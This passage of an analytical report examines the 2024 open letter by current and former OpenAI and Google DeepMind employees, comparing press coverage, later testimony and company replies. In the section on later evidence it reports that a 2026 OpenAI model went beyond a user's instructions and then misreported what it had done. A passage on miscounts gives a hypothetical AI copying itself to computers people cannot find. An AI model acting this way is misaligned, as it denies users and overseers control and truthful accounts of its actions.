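Whether the AGI forecast comes true will depend partly on the definition of AGI. Roose describes it as a program that can do anything a human can. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that, by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. A date that sounded extreme in 2024 now looks reasonable on OpenAI's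 definition, though there is more room for doubt on Roose's harder standard. Events so far neither confirm nor refute the 70 percent figure.

Roose mentions two possible sources of bias. Some former employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that he says critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios, and the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement the year before. The ties to effective altruism are a good reason to be careful with the forecasts, which depend heavily on judgment. The lawsuit gave the newspaper a financial interest in a dispute with the company it was covering, though the story includes Microsoft's denial and OpenAI's reply. Neither makes much difference to the Bing allegation, which is a factual claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

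### "So thin"

Casey Newton published the best-argued criticism the same day in Platformer. He wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in the Times story, the Bing test, and noted that Microsoft denied it. He also criticized people who sign such letters for not connecting their general worries to particular products and decisions, and for having "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice.

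Newton suggested that the charges might "feel so thin" because the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. This is plausible, and such restrictions are the letter's main complaint, but the explanation doesn't supply the missing evidence. An employee with a damning secret and one with only a vague unease would sound much the same to a reporter if neither could give details. Kokotajlo's willingness to talk about the Bing test suggests that the signatories were not completely silenced, although he may have judged that some disclosures were safer than others.

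Newton was right about the evidence available on June 4, but he went too far in faulting the letter for its lack of detail, because the signatories were asking for permission to give details. He seems to have partly agreed, since he ended by writing that people at AI companies who feel the weight of what is coming should be able to talk about it "now, and in the open".

Two other signatories sounded much milder than Kokotajlo. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his own employers, but he had never worked at OpenAI, so his statement neither supports nor weakens the charge of recklessness against the company.

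Ziegler told O'Brien that he had not been afraid to speak out internally when he worked at OpenAI. "I'm less interested in scolding OpenAI," he said. He hoped that all the frontier AI companies would use the moment to increase oversight and transparency. But Ziegler left in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and Kokotajlo arrived, so the two men were describing different periods. Ziegler also worried that the rush to commercialise AI was now pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard the risks, so he and Kokotajlo disagreed less about the industry's direction than about how harshly to criticise OpenAI.

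### What came out later

The first substantial evidence beyond the June 2024 Times story came on September 17, when Saunders (2024) gave a Senate subcommittee the *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He said that OpenAI had pioneered some kinds of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that, for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He added that the leaders of the superalignment team and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

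The security flaws are the most concrete part of the testimony. They fit Aschenbrenner's account that he wrote a memo about poor security at OpenAI, shared it with the board after a major incident, and received an official warning for sharing it. By mid-June 2024, Mowshowitz had seen no denial from the company. The weakness is more credible because two former members of the same team described it, though they may have discussed it with each other. The testimony also suggests that at least one signatory had more to tell than he had told Roose. But Saunders still gave no example of OpenAI cutting testing short for a launch.

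Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk had sued over the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not show whether Murati was right about the review. Her testimony matters here because she was a senior executive and had not signed the letter.

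In 2026 OpenAI's own leaders began to describe the race much as Kokotajlo might have. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September that racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported that the Hugging Face breach had by then led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. Pachocki was writing about every laboratory, and about systems far more capable than those of 2024. His statement supports Kokotajlo's fear of where the race was heading, but it is not an admission that OpenAI was already reckless when Kokotajlo left.

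The same week, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. His criticism fits Nanda's view that the problem was never limited to OpenAI.

Reports from late September 2026 offer evidence both for and against the charge of recklessness. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the company disregarded emails from staff who worried about how it was monitoring and securing its newest models. That fits Saunders's testimony that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. But IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a planned release after tests showed that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. Holding the model back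 was the opposite of releasing first and fixing later. However, OpenAI did so more than two years after Saunders left, and after the Hugging Face breach, so the decision is weak evidence about the company he had worked for.

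## How did other outlets present the letter, and how did the companies respond?

Unlike Roose, most other reporters had only the letter, a written statement from Kokotajlo, OpenAI's reply and the Times story. Of nine other outlets that covered the letter, only the Associated Press and CNN interviewed a signatory. Both spoke to Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021, earlier than any other named signatory from the company. None of the nine added a specific new allegation about how OpenAI handled safety. Their stories still differ a good deal, mostly because they lead with different parts of the letter.

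### What each outlet put first

The Associated Press and Axios led with protection for workers. O'Brien opened his AP story with the request that companies "protect employees who flag safety risks", and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* has "Protect AI whistleblowers" in its headline. This emphasis fits the letter best, since all four principles concern what employees may say and to whom. But O'Brien explains only the demand about non-disparagement agreements in detail, and he doesn't mention that the group also wanted protection for sharing confidential information. Axios quotes the demand about confidential information but doesn't mention extinction or name any of the signatories.

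TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* focuses on concealment. The signatories wrote that AI companies have unpublished information about the risks, but they accused no company by name, and Nanda had no complaint about Google DeepMind. One version of the TIME story also quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, whose research found that 82 percent of Americans do not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Colson complained that nobody was requiring companies to test their models for safety, a separate issue from the right to warn.

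Three outlets put "human extinction" in their headlines: Fox Business (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*) and the technology sites Tom's Guide (*OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*) and Digital Trends (*AI researchers warn of 'human extinction' threat without further oversight*). The phrase appears once in the letter, at the end of a list of risks that starts with inequality. Fox Business includes Kokotajlo's 70 percent forecast but none of the four principles, so its readers don't learn what the group wants. In the Washington Post's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, Verma and Tiku softened "extinction", writing that AI systems could "become autonomous and cause significant death".

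CNBC stressed the lack of oversight. Its story, which Newsio reposted, lists the signatories correctly and covers all four principles. It quotes the group on "serious risks" without specifying them, and much of it is about OpenAI's other troubles that spring. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) also covers the demands carefully but describes the dangers only vaguely.

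On PBS NewsHour, Bennett and Hudgins interviewed Bobby Allyn, an NPR reporter who had spoken to one of the employees that day. When Bennett asked what the group wanted, Allyn said the group thought OpenAI was chasing profits and market share too aggressively. He did not describe the letter's four principles. He called killer robots "kind of a theoretical academic exercise" and then discussed deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation.

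| Outlet | Headline, or opening words | Main emphasis | Signatories given | Signatory interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | "Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public" | concealed dangers | 13 | none |
| Associated Press, O'Brien | "Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks" | worker protection | 13 | Ziegler |
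| CNN | "OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks' and calls for whistleblower protections" | transparency and worker protection | no figure | Ziegler |
| CNBC, reposted by Newsio | "rapid advancement despite a lack of oversight" (opening) | lack of oversight | no total, but the groups add up to 13 | none |
| Axios | "OpenAI insiders' call: Protect AI whistleblowers" | worker protection | "more than a dozen" | none |
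| Washington Post, Verma and Tiku | "AI employees warn of technology's dangers, call for sweeping company changes" | grave risks and company reform | 13 | none; quotes Kokotajlo's statement |
| Fox Business | "OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'" | extinction | no total, but the groups add up to 13 | none; quotes Kokotajlo from the Times |
| SiliconANGLE | "In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks" | transparency | 13 | none |
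| PBS NewsHour, Bennett and Hudgins | "undue risk and without sufficient oversight" (opening) | profit before safety | no figure | none; interviews Allyn |

Eight of the nine stories date from June 4 or 5. The Fox Business story is undated and links to reports from an Apple conference that CNN treated as upcoming on June 4, so the surviving version is probably later.

### Miscounts and lost qualifiers

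In the text that the NZ Herald carries, Roose wrote that the group "includes nine current and former OpenAI employees". The published letter lists eleven: five named former employees, four anonymous current ones and two anonymous former ones. Roose may have left out the last two, or they may have signed after he got his figure.

Newsmax's *Current, Former AI Employees Pen Letter of Warning* (2024) says that the letter had eleven signatories in total and that every current employee signed anonymously, but Nanda, a current employee, signed by name. Newsmax took OpenAI's reply from The Guardian, where Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* correctly counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Newsmax may have used the OpenAI count and missed the Google DeepMind one.

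Several outlets, including the Post, SiliconANGLE, Digital Trends and Newsmax, also counted Anthropic among the signatories' employers. The only connection was Nanda, who used to work there. The phrase "current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic" is defensible if read literally, but it suggests discontent inside a company where no known signatory worked at the time.

Other errors made the group sound more extreme than it was. The signatories call employees "among the few people" who can hold AI companies accountable, but TIME described them as the only ones. The signatories also wrote that AI companies cannot "all" be relied upon to share what they know, which leaves open that some can be. Fox Business and Tom's Guide left out "all" when they paraphrased this, and Newsmax left it out of a direct quotation. In the New York Post, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024)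 attributed to the whole group the claim that Google and OpenAI were locked in a "reckless race". The letter does not contain the word "reckless", which Kokotajlo had used only about OpenAI.

In CNN's *OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks'*, Kelly mistakenly wrote that loss of control is "known as 'singularity'". That term usually refers to a point at which AI improves so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows. People could lose control of an AI system long before then, for example if it copied itself to computers they could not find. The signatories do not mention a singularity, and readers who think the idea is science fiction might dismiss the more ordinary worry about losing control too.

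### How the AP and Post stories changed

The version of the AP story in the Daily Journal quotes only one signatory, Kokotajlo, whose written statement accused companies of "disregarding the risks". The later version quotes Ziegler first, with a milder remark about "strong incentives to barrel ahead without adequate caution". O'Brien cut the "disregarding" line, moved the rest of Kokotajlo's statement down and ended with Ziegler saying he was not much interested in scolding OpenAI. O'Brien also added Ziegler's point that the group cared about fairness, misuse and lost jobs as well as catastrophe.

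The two AP versions give nearly the same facts about OpenAI, but the early one centers on a man who had resigned in protest and the later one on a man who had felt free to speak up at work. Newspapers that never updated the early version left their readers with the angrier account. Both versions disclose that the AP had a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but the interview is enough to explain the later version's softer tone.

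The Post's story became harsher in a later version. In the earlier version, the employees ask companies to commit to more transparency and a culture of criticism. The later one, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2024), names OpenAI in the first sentence and says the employees are demanding "sweeping changes". It also adds that they want companies to "lift nondisclosure agreements", an overstatement that Roose had also made.

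### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave different outlets much the same statement. The company said it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". It promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society, and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and new Safety and Security Committee.

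The hotline met part of the second principle. According to Warren and Trahan, OpenAI later told senators that it had introduced the hotline in March 2024, a month earlier than AIWI's date. Staff could use it to raise concerns about AI safety as well as breaches of law or policy. The signatories had also asked for the process to be verifiably anonymous, open to former employees, and connected to regulators and an independent expert body as well as the board. OpenAI did not claim that its hotline had any of these features.

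The committee met none of the letter's four requests. OpenAI had set it up on May 28, a week before the letter, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so an employee who thought he was rushing a launch could not have relied on it to be independent of him. In September, OpenAI gave the committee independent leadership under Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and the power to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). These changes made the committee a much stronger check on the company but gave employees no new right to speak.

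OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle in May, when it dropped its non-disparagement terms. In its statement, the company praised debate, in the spirit of the third principle, but made no commitment on that point. It did not address retaliation against people who disclose confidential information.

Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, especially under such commercial pressure. In a fuller reply to Fox Business, OpenAI said it did not release technology until the necessary safeguards were in place, and argued that the 92 percent of Fortune 500 companies using its products would not subscribe if they were unsafe. This did little to settle the question, because business customers can judge whether a chatbot is reliable enough for office work, but not how well OpenAI tests its unreleased models for dangerous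 capabilities. The signatories said outsiders lacked this kind of knowledge.

Fox Business also reports that OpenAI agreed with "the letter's call for government regulation", but that call came from interviews, not the letter. OpenAI therefore supported a demand on lawmakers but did not respond to most of the demands on the company.

### Google's silence

A Google spokesman declined to comment to the Times. Mowshowitz quotes the line reporting this, but the NZ Herald's copy of the article omits it. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME and did not immediately respond to Axios. Mowshowitz preferred Google's lack of comment to OpenAI's statement, which he called a "non-response". Most of the coverage was about OpenAI, so staying silent probably did Google little harm, but it was unclear whether the company would accept any of the four principles. Anthropic did not reply to the Post's request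 for comment.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and the letters to Altman

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on the same day. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) confirms the June 4 date and examines the essay's argument that AGI could arrive by 2027, the year by which Kokotajlo gave it even odds. None of the nine outlets mentioned the essay in their stories about the letter. Newton mentioned it in Platformer and preferred it as "a more complete view of the problem", although he found its hypotheses just as untestable as earlier ones. Aschenbrenner's name is not on the letter, and there is no public evidence that he and the signatories coordinated their timing.

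Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, citing the letter's website, righttowarn.ai, and Kelly's CNN story. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman a longer letter. They shared it first with The Verge, which reported on it in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

Warren and Trahan cite Roose's story in at least eight footnotes. It is their source for the Bing test, for the claim that OpenAI silenced its staff, and even for the open letter, which they wrongly date to July. Their reliance on the Times helps explain why they attributed a line from Kokotajlo's resignation email to the whole group. The footnotes are evidence of the story's reach, but they don't independently support its claims.

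The lawmakers' letter shows that Microsoft had admitted the GPT-4 test in India by early August 2024, well before the 2026 date that Madhyamam's account suggests. Citing the Times, the lawmakers write that the company "initially denied that this secret testing occurred, before reversing course". The Times had presumably updated its story by then.

Warren and Trahan asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews since the India test, and requested a full list of products that had bypassed them. They also wanted to know how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They gave Altman until August 22 to answer.
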